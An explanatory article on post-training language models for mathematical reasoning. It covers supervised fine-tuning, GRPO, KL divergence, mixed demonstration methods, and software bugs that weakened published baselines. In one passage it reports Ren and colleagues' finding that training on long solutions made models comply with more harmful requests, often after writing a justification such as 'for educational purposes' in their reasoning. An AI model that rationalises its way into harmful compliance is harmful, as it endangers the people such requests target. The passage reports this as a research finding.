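# Training language models to reason with demonstrations, critiques and preferences alongside reinforcement learning

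## What rewards, demonstrations, critiques and preferences each tell a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then make it better at following instructions and solving problems in a second phase called post-training. In mathematics, programming and logic, much of post-training focuses on the chain of reasoning, which is the working the model writes out before its final answer. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problems itself and a score for each attempt makes that attempt more or less likely in future. Developers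 can supplement either method with written critiques and with judgements that one answer is better than another.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies easily to language models. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

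A small algebra problem shows what is at stake. The task is to solve 5(x − 3) = 2x + 6, and the policy produces this rollout:

1. 5x − 15 = 2x + 6
2. 3x − 15 = 6
3. 3x = −9
4. x = −3

The first two lines are right. The third subtracts 15 from the right-hand side instead of adding it, and should be 3x = 21. The fourth line follows from the third. The right answer is 7.

### Imitating a worked solution

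A demonstration is a worked solution by a person or by another model. SFT trains the policy to raise the probability of each of its tokens, by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t of the demonstration, and π is the policy. A token that the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on demonstrated tokens that the policy was unlikely to write. A demonstration is a dense source of information because every token supplies a target.

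A demonstration, though, gives the model information about text it did not write. A correct solution to the algebra problem never contains "3x = −9", so SFT on that solution gives the model no practice at noticing or repairing the slip. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, class SFT with behaviour cloning, the older technique of copying an expert's actions. Like behaviour cloning, SFT depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors can compound once the model has strayed from the paths it saw in training.

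Training is off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere (a person, a stronger model or an old copy of the policy) and on-policy when the current policy has just produced it. Zhao and colleagues observe that off-policy text can contain solutions the model would not yet reliably produce, while on-policy text reveals the mistakes it actually makes.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. For each token in the training text, the formula takes the change to the model's parameters that would make that token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the text, and the coefficient depends on the score and may be negative.

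### Scoring whole attempts with GRPO

In the simplest case the score is a verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs unit tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. *DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm that much of the later work uses to learn from such scores, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier methods trained a second network, the value function, to predict how well an attempt would go, and judged the attempt against that prediction. GRPO judges it against other attempts at the same problem:

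1. The policy makes G attempts at one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; later work often uses 8 or 16.
2. The checker scores them, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Every token of attempt i receives the same advantage Aᵢ.
5. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability in the favoured direction beyond a set ratio to its old value, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy.

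Suppose that the policy tries the algebra problem eight times and reaches 7 twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above the mean and the six failures 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Some implementations divide by seven in place of eight inside the square root, which shrinks the two values to +1.62 and −0.54.)

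The division in the third step affects how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a problem equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast, which is the average direction favouring the correct attempts minus the average direction favouring the wrong ones. A group with four successes in eight has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a group with one success has 0.33, so the harder problem gets two thirds as much weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, weights the contrast by the square of the standard deviation, so the harder problem gets only 44% as much. Which is preferable depends on the aim. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias, but it also treats the loss of weight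 on problems with few correct answers as a drawback, since those rare successes may be worth learning from. The proof leaves out clipping and the penalty, so it describes the first step after sampling and only approximates later ones.

### Groups without signal

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. The policy has spent its tokens and the problem changes nothing. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both outcomes, and so teaches something, with probability

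1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This comes to about 99% at p = 0.5, 83% at 0.2, 34% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. A larger group of 64 attempts raises the figure at p = 0.01 to 47%, but takes eight times as much computation.

These cases are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B try 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, either none or all eight of its attempts were correct. Bay and Yearick used published solve rates for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 215,608 problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. Groups with only failures are more common on harder problems. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found no correct attempt in more than 80%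 of groups at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems.

It is harder to establish whether the wasted groups also make the final model worse. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the relative performance of the model across training checkpoints. But a weaker model fails more problems whatever the reason for its weakness, so the correlation alone is little evidence that the wasted groups are the cause. Better evidence comes from Koyluoglu's intervention, which predicted before any sampling which problems were likely to produce mixed groups, and concentrated on those. Training then added 5.4 points of accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 4.1 when problems were drawn at random, averaged over two runs at each method's best settings. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO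 that discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

Better problem selection can move effort towards problems that the model sometimes solves, but it cannot help the model learn from a problem it never solves, because there is no success to compare with the failures. Learning from such a problem requires a signal other than the final-answer reward.

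A group with mixed rewards may not teach the model anything useful either, because the checker may be wrong. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes a group of eight correct attempts in which the checker marks one as incorrect. That attempt receives an advantage of −2.47, and each of the other seven receives +0.35. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the mistake, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all the rewards are the same. If the checker errs independently on 5% of attempts, it will mark at least one attempt as incorrect in about a third of all-correct groups of eight.

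### One score across thousands of tokens

Even when the reward is accurate and the group is well mixed, the reward doesn't show which parts of an attempt caused its result. Working this out is called credit assignment. In the algebra rollout, all four lines receive −0.58, so the update makes the two correct lines less likely along with the wrong one.

The value of a partial solution is the probability that the policy, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. The ideal credit for a step is the change in value it causes. *OPPO* (2026) applies this definition to single tokens. Suppose the value is 0.25 at the start, 0.40 after line 1, 0.50 after line 2, and zero after lines 3 and 4. The credits for the four lines are then +0.15, +0.10, −0.50 and 0. They add up to −0.25, which is the reward of the attempt minus the value at the start. GRPO has the right total but no information about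 how to divide it among the steps, so it spreads it evenly.

This crude rule works because its errors tend to average out over many rollouts. A sound line turns up in successful attempts more often than a faulty alternative does, so the updates that favour it come to outweigh those against it. The updates are noisy, though, and the noise grows with the length of the rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that rollouts range from about 500 tokens on school-level arithmetic to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics, and that the even spread works better on shorter ones. Yang and colleagues used another model to find the first error in failed attempts, and more than 60% of these errors came after the fiftieth step. In those attempts GRPO would penalise fifty or more sound steps for a later fault.

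The opposite error also occurs. If a rollout contains two slips that cancel, it arrives at 7, and the update reinforces both of them.

### Spreading and concentrating probability

Many of the methods that add supervision do so by pulling the policy's next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher. For that they need a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

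KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(j) log (P(j) / Q(j))

The sum is over the possible tokens j. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change the result, which is called the forward KL when P is the teacher and Q is the student, and the reverse KL when P is the student and Q is the teacher.

Take the point in the algebra problem just after "3x − 15 = 6", and suppose that only three tokens are possible. The teacher favours "Add" and "So", which both open a correct next line, and gives little weight to "Subtract", which opens the mistake. Two imperfect students compare as follows, with natural logarithms:

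| | "Add" | "So" | "Subtract" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that concentrates | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

For the second student the forward sum is 0.49 log(0.49/0.96) + 0.49 log(0.49/0.02) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.02), or −0.33 + 1.57 + 0 = 1.24. The 1.57 comes from "So", a token that the teacher uses half the time and this student has almost dropped. Forward KL weights each gap by the teacher's probabilities, so it is lower for the student that spreads its probability over everything the teacher might write, even though that student has a 40% chance of making the mistake. Reverse KL weights each gap by the student's own probabilities, so that 40% raises it sharply, and it is lower for the student that concentrates on one good option.

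Zucchet and Linderman (2026) qualify this in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. If the student can match the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL give the same result, and the choice between them matters only when student and teacher are far apart. They prove that a student trained to convergence on forward KL makes more spread-out predictions than its teacher on average. Reverse KL usually makes predictions less spread out, but in their small simulated model it also made them more spread out when the teacher was very diffuse or the task was too large for the student.

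The two directions of KL divergence also correspond to the two training methods. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) derives both correspondences. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the demonstrator's distribution to the policy, plus a constant. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a target distribution, which is the starting policy with its successful answers given more weight.

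Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, even though it concentrates probability and could abandon what the model knew before. At similar gains on the new task, SFT lost much more accuracy on other tasks. They explain this with a simulation that uses bell curves. A policy with a single peak does forget more under reverse KL, but a policy with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task can shift the second and leave the first alone. In the language models, removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, whereas training on the model's own fresh attempts did protect old skills. Refreshing the data just once per pass through the training set reduced forgetting substantially. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this finding, since its on-policy methods reached equal task performance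 while moving the model less far from where it began.

On-policy data and reverse KL don't always come together, because at the level of single tokens a developer can choose the source of the text and the direction of the divergence separately. Zucchet and Linderman varied them separately in distillation, the training of a student to match a teacher's probabilities, and found that reverse KL narrowed the student's predictions, while on-policy sampling did not.

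### Four sources and one wrong line

The checker returns 0 for the faulty rollout that ended in x = −3. That is at most one bit of information, and usually less. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain.

A demonstration would run 5x − 15 = 2x + 6, 3x − 15 = 6, 3x = 21, x = 7. It contains everything needed to solve the problem but doesn't refer to the attempt. Here a reader can compare the two and quickly find the error in the third line, but a different solution might collect the terms in another order, so its steps wouldn't match those in the attempt.

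A critique would read: "Line 3 subtracts 15 from the right-hand side. Add 15 to both sides, which gives 3x = 21." It shows where the error is, what it is and how to fix it. A process reward model, which scores each step, can also locate the error but doesn't offer a fix. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such feedback as richer than a score and easier to produce than a full demonstration. However, a further procedure has to convert the critique into an update, because it is neither a number nor a target text. A critique can also be wrong, and one that confidently blamed line 2 would do harm that a score of 0 could not.

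A preference requires a second attempt to compare with the first. Suppose another rollout stops at "3x − 15 = 6" without giving an answer. The checker gives both attempts 0, so the pair provides no training signal for GRPO. A judge can still prefer the unfinished attempt because everything in it is true, or the first because it looks complete. Developers commonly fit a reward model to many such comparisons so that it can score new attempts, and the scores will reflect any habitual bias in the judging.

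| | Verifiable reward | Demonstration | Critique | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it conveys | Whether the final answer passed | One complete way to succeed, token by token | What is wrong in this attempt, where, and sometimes how to fix it | Which of two attempts is better |
| Who can supply it | A program with a known answer or tests | An expert or a capable model | A person or a model; compilers and tests give a limited form | A person or a model |
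| Cost | Low per check, but many rollouts | High from experts; lower from a model, if a good enough one exists | Moderate; someone must read each attempt | Moderate per pair, high in bulk |
| Applies to the model's own attempts? | Yes | No, in its usual form | Yes | Yes, if the pairs are fresh; stored pairs often come from other models |
| Typical error | Passes a right answer with faulty reasoning, or rejects a correct one in an unexpected format | Teaches steps the model cannot reproduce, or copies the demonstrator's faults | Blames a sound step or misses the real fault | Favours length, polish or confidence over correctness |

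Cost most limits the sources that give a model the most information. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) list expert annotations, step-by-step reasoning traces and preference data among the scarce and expensive signals. A stronger model can often replace the expert, but as Song and colleagues point out, developers of the strongest models have no better model to copy.

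## Training on worked solutions before or during reinforcement learning

Researchers usually combine demonstrations with a final-answer reward by running SFT on worked solutions first, then reinforcement learning on the resulting model. In 2025 several research groups proposed using the solutions during reinforcement learning itself, and reported better results than with the two-stage sequence. A later check found that software bugs had lowered the two-stage scores in several of these comparisons.

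### Collecting and filtering solutions

Demonstrations of long mathematical reasoning usually come from a stronger model. Most of the methods below use the same data set, OpenR1-Math-46k-8192, which pairs about 46,000 problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, made it from a larger public collection by removing solutions longer than 8,192 tokens and those whose final answer an automatic checker marked wrong.

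In rejection sampling, the demonstrator tries each problem many times and the developer keeps an attempt that passes, which yields a usable solution for more of the problems. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, allowed the model Qwen3-14B up to 128 attempts per problem, kept one correct attempt for each, and ended with 15,607 demonstrations.

None of these filters checks the reasoning, so a solution can pass if its errors cancel out, and SFT then trains the model to copy those errors. The length limit probably has a drawback too, because hard problems tend to need long solutions and so are removed more often. Some developers also have the model rewrite a reference solution in its own style before training on it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the training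 text close to what the model would write anyway, so that SFT does less damage to its existing abilities.

A model trained on worked solutions may learn the mathematics in them, or it may learn the way of working. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by training the base version of Qwen3-14B, which has had no post-training, on different kinds of solution. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

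| Training data | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Long mathematics solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the thinking | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
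| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The solutions in the third row keep the tidy summary and answer at the end but omit the searching, checking and backtracking before it, and most of the gain disappears. Solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, contain no geometry or number theory, yet they helped more with competition problems than tidy solutions to real mathematics problems did. This suggests that much of what transfers is procedure. The NuminaMath solutions, which Ren and colleagues treat as low quality, made the model worse on all four tests.

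A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less from the same Countdown solutions, rising only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH-500. Ren and colleagues suspect that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without its function. They also found that training on long solutions made models comply with a larger share of harmful requests, often after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning. The effect was much smaller when the solutions contained no thinking.

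### Whether imitation carries over to new problems

The influential paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. The experiment used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave directions by compass point during training and had to use left and right in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through a first round of SFT, and received equal computation.

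| Score under the changed rule (%) | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text (accuracy per step) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images (accuracy per step) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The drop from 80.8 to 1.3 is what one would expect of a model that keeps answering "northeast" when the only legal moves are left and right.

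However, the model trained with reinforcement learning had an extra advantage because it could revise an answer several times after reading a verifier's response. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the card game under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of revision but by only 0.48 points with one, so practice at revision accounts for much of the gain.

Chu and colleagues also found that every reinforcement learning run failed without a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The untrained model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checker could not extract an answer to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful, because reinforcement learning that started from a heavily trained SFT model could not restore performance under the changed rule.

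Later researchers closed much of the gap by improving the conditions for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the memorising largely to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can lower its loss without using the rule. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on a set of decision-making tasks, including harder versions and versions with altered instructions.

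Stopping training too early can also look like a failure to generalise. After one pass through their mathematics data, Ren and colleagues saw the familiar pattern of better mathematics scores and little or no gain elsewhere. When they continued to eight passes, scores on programming, science and instruction-following dipped, then recovered, and in most cases ended above the base model's. Repetition helped more than variety for the same amount of training. Eight passes over about 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Overtraining lowered even the mathematics scores, but only with a high, constant learning rate over sixteen passes.

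Hou and colleagues examined how the amount of training text affects the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem processes eight attempts, while SFT usually gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other fields, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one solution per problem scored lower, but SFT on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, came close. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number reinforcement learning had produced, brought SFT to the same level as reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues point out that many of the intermediate steps in incorrect attempts are right.

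With the best mixture of sources, SFT outperformed reinforcement learning. But 90% of the text in that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence that SFT can copy what a model learns through reinforcement learning than that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. Some of the original gap may also be due to how the model formatted its answers. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question, so the scoring program was probably failing to find the model's answers.

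Reinforcement learning and SFT also have different effects on a model's range of solutions, which accuracy does not measure. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 solutions per problem from public models, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT added distinct correct solutions but did not remove the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning after SFT then removed many of the wrong solutions.

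This finding fits a pattern in pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Reinforcement learning improves the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original model matches or overtakes the trained one because it still has correct approaches that the trained model has lost. The finding also gives a reason for the usual practice of training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the public models they compared differed in training data as well as training method. The SFT models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and solutions from a strong outside model may add new approaches whatever the training algorithm.

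### Putting demonstrations into the rollout group

One argument for mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning is that they can supply a correct solution when the policy fails. GRPO gets no signal from problems the policy never solves, and in the two-stage sequence the demonstrations have already been used by the time those failures occur. Another concern is that SFT as a first stage makes a model overconfident and leaves reinforcement learning too few different attempts to choose among. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Learning While Staying Curious*, but their measurements support only a weak form of the claim. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, was higher after ordinary SFT (0.31) than in the base model (0.15), but lower than after a modified SFT (0.43).

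The difficulty is how much weight a demonstration should get. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update is a reinforcement learning update with an unusual reward. If y* is the demonstration for problem x, the reward is

1 / π(y* | x) for reproducing y* exactly, and 0 for anything else.

A demonstration with a probability of one in a million under the policy thus gets a reward of a million. Long solutions are far less probable than that, so their rewards are far larger. GRPO's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mixed methods differ mainly in how they reconcile the two scales.

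LUFFY, the method of Yan, Li and colleagues, places the demonstration in the group as if it were one of the policy's own attempts. The group usually contains seven policy rollouts and one demonstration. If all seven rollouts fail, the demonstration gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal now provides one. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no effect.

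The policy did not write the demonstration, so LUFFY must also correct for off-policy text. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the model that wrote it. If that second probability is taken as 1, the contribution is just π, the policy's own probability for the token. This is a poor rule for learning something new, since the tokens that the policy most needs to learn count least. LUFFY replaces π with a shaping function:

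f(π) = π / (π + λ)

The training objective for a demonstrated token is its advantage times f(π), where π is the probability the model gives the token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that differentiating this gives a weight of f′(π) = λ / (π + λ)². With λ = 0.1, a rare token with π = 0.01 has a weight of 0.1 / 0.11² = 8.26, and a common token with π = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1 / 1² = 0.1.

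Those weights apply to changes in π itself. SFT works with the logarithm of π, and multiplying by π converts one to the other, which allows a direct comparison:

| Weight on the token's log-probability | Rare token (π = 0.01) | Common token (π = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling, no shaping | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| LUFFY, λ = 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Without shaping, the common token has ninety times the weight of the rare one, but shaping makes their weights nearly equal, as in SFT. LUFFY differs from SFT on tokens to which the policy assigns almost no probability. Its weight peaks at 0.25 when π equals λ and falls to 0.001 at π = 0.0001, where SFT would still apply a weight of 1. LUFFY therefore pulls the policy towards unlikely steps but has little effect on those with almost no probability. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced the method with λ = 0.1, chosen after trying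 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

Yan, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments concentrated on mathematics, used one demonstration per problem and left larger models untried.

Other methods keep the SFT loss and control when or how strongly it acts:

- ReLIFT alternates. It runs reinforcement learning, collects the problems with low success rates, trains on their demonstrations with SFT, and resumes.
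- SRFT adds the SFT loss and the reinforcement learning loss in every batch, with a weight that depends on the policy's entropy.
- HPT decides problem by problem. If every rollout fails, it applies SFT to the demonstration; otherwise it applies GRPO.
- CHORD moves weight from the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss on a schedule, and scales individual tokens according to the policy's uncertainty about them.

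Prefix-RFT and UFT belong to the same family but show the policy only the opening of a solution.

### The faulty baselines

A mixed method is worth its complexity only if it beats SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that published comparisons had understated how well this sequence performs, mostly because of two software bugs.

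The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models across many processors. A full batch of solutions is too big to process at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which to change the model's parameters) and makes a single update. To save memory on the graphics processors, developers can keep the optimiser, which makes the update, in the computer's main memory. With this option on, DeepSpeed sent the optimiser only the first micro-batch's gradients. In a batch of four micro-batches, three quarters of the solutions would have had no effect, and no error message appeared. The bug dated from September 2024 and affected popular training programs that rely on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. DeepSpeed has since adopted a fix from Limozin and colleagues.

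The second bug was that OpenRLHF averaged the loss over each mini-batch and then averaged those means. If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as each token in the second. Solutions vary widely in length, so this distorted almost every update.

The mixed methods were trained in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baseline scores they were compared against. Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of the bugs by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT, using three random seeds per condition, and averaging its scores on five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro. The average was 48.3 with both bugs present, 49.1 with only the loss fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. SFT in verl, an independent implementation, averaged 53.8.

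SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Its developers ran SFT with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size that the other groups used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated those settings, SFT scored 48.3 on the same tests. Against better-tuned SFT, SRFT's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Limozin and colleagues then ran the whole sequence, SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO, with three seeds on the data set that the mixed methods had used. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each because of the cost, and took the scores for SRFT and HPT from the original papers.

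| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other fields | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Origin of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 | Own runs, three seeds |
| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 | Own runs, three seeds |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 | Rerun, one seed |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 | Rerun, one seed |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 | Original paper |
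| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 | Original paper |

The mathematics columns average six tests for Qwen and five for Llama. The other fields, science and general knowledge, have three tests. Prefix-RFT's published mathematics score with Qwen, 51.8, was also below that of corrected SFT alone.

On mathematics with Qwen, the corrected sequence scored 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best mixed method, and its scores varied by only about 0.3 points between seeds. Scores can vary more than that between laboratories, though. LUFFY's original paper reported 50.1, and the rerun scored 3.8 points lower, a difference as large as the sequence's lead over SRFT. If anything, the published figures favor the mixed methods, but ranking the sequence firmly against SRFT and HPT would require running all of them under the same conditions.

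The result with Llama is much harder to dismiss. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7, while the best mixed method scored 21.5. Llama had been trained on little mathematics before post-training, whereas Qwen2.5-Math had been trained on a lot and could solve some problems from the start. When reinforcement learning began after SFT, Llama was earning about 60% of the available reward, but the LUFFY and ReLIFT runs began near zero and never passed 30%. A model learns the basics slowly from one demonstration among seven failed rollouts. The scores for SRFT and HPT come from runs with a simpler prompt, because earlier groups had found that Llama could not follow the full one, though it could after sound SFT. LUFFY and ReLIFT did no better when Limozin and colleagues ran them with the full prompt.

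SFT followed by GRPO also takes less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT, but only if the GRPO stage is shortened. With 50 steps of GRPO at a higher learning rate, the sequence still averaged 55.6 on mathematics and 59.2 in other fields. Limozin and colleagues estimate its training computation at 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations (2.43 for SFT and 1.20 for GRPO), against 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. At the same rate per step, the full 500 steps, which produced the headline score of 57.0, would bring the total to about 14 × 10¹⁹, roughly twice LUFFY's. None of these figures includes the computation used to generate the demonstrations.

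These findings don't rule out mixed methods. Outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5, compared with 59.9 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and SFT alone did worse than every mixed method in the table. Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and could not confirm exactly how the developers of ReLIFT and HPT had run their SFT baselines. They also did not test mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning after a sound SFT stage. The developers of the mixed methods had not reported such a test either, because they meant their methods to replace the separate SFT stage.

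Scores from Wang and colleagues, who used the same model and data, are consistent with the correction. Their ordinary SFT followed by GRPO averaged 53.7 on mathematics, about even with the published scores they list for mixed methods, which range from 52.1 for LUFFY to 54.8 for RL-PLUS. Their own method, CurioSFT, adds a second target during SFT, a flattened copy of the model's own next-token distribution, to keep the model's later attempts varied. CurioSFT followed by GRPO reached 58.7.

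That five-point gain may come partly from a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues' plain SFT scored 26.7 on AIME 2024, 85.8 on MATH-500 and 50.4 on OlympiadBench. Limozin and colleagues measured 25.8, 85.9 and 50.4 on the same tests with the bugs in place, though the match could be a coincidence. The two groups seem to grade another test, Minerva, differently, so their overall averages are not directly comparable. On the other five tests, CurioSFT with GRPO averages 59.4, and the corrected plain sequence averages 59.6.

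### Newer single-stage methods

Researchers have continued to propose ways of merging the stages. RASFT, which Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RASFT*, remains a form of SFT but adjusts the influence of each demonstration to the model's current ability. The model attempts a problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, ζ, sets the weight of the demonstration:

weight = W_min + (1 − ζ)(W_max − W_min)

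The method gives the demonstration its maximum weight, W_max, when the model always fails the problem, and its minimum weight, W_min, when the model always solves it. The method also trains on the model's own correct attempts, with a fixed weight, and discards incorrect ones. Further factors reduce the update for tokens to which the model assigns low probability and limit how far the model drifts from the starting model.

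On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RASFT averaged 27.7 on six mathematics tests, compared with 13.5 for SFT and 25.0 for the best earlier variant of SFT. Removing the model's own attempts lowered RASFT's average to 25.1, and fixing the demonstration's weight lowered it to 25.5, so both parts contributed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, RASFT's advantage over earlier variants was only 0.2 points (32.3 against 32.1). In a separate comparison with GRPO, RASFT scored 23.5 and GRPO scored 20.3.

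Miao and colleagues trained on 10,000 solutions from NuminaMath, the collection that made Ren and colleagues' model worse. Their plain SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.4 on six tests. Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions and averaged 52.2 on the same tests. They also allowed longer answers and sampled more conservatively, so not all of the difference comes from the data, but the difference is many times larger than any gain from RASFT's weighting. It is not known whether RASFT would still help with strong demonstrations, or whether it would beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

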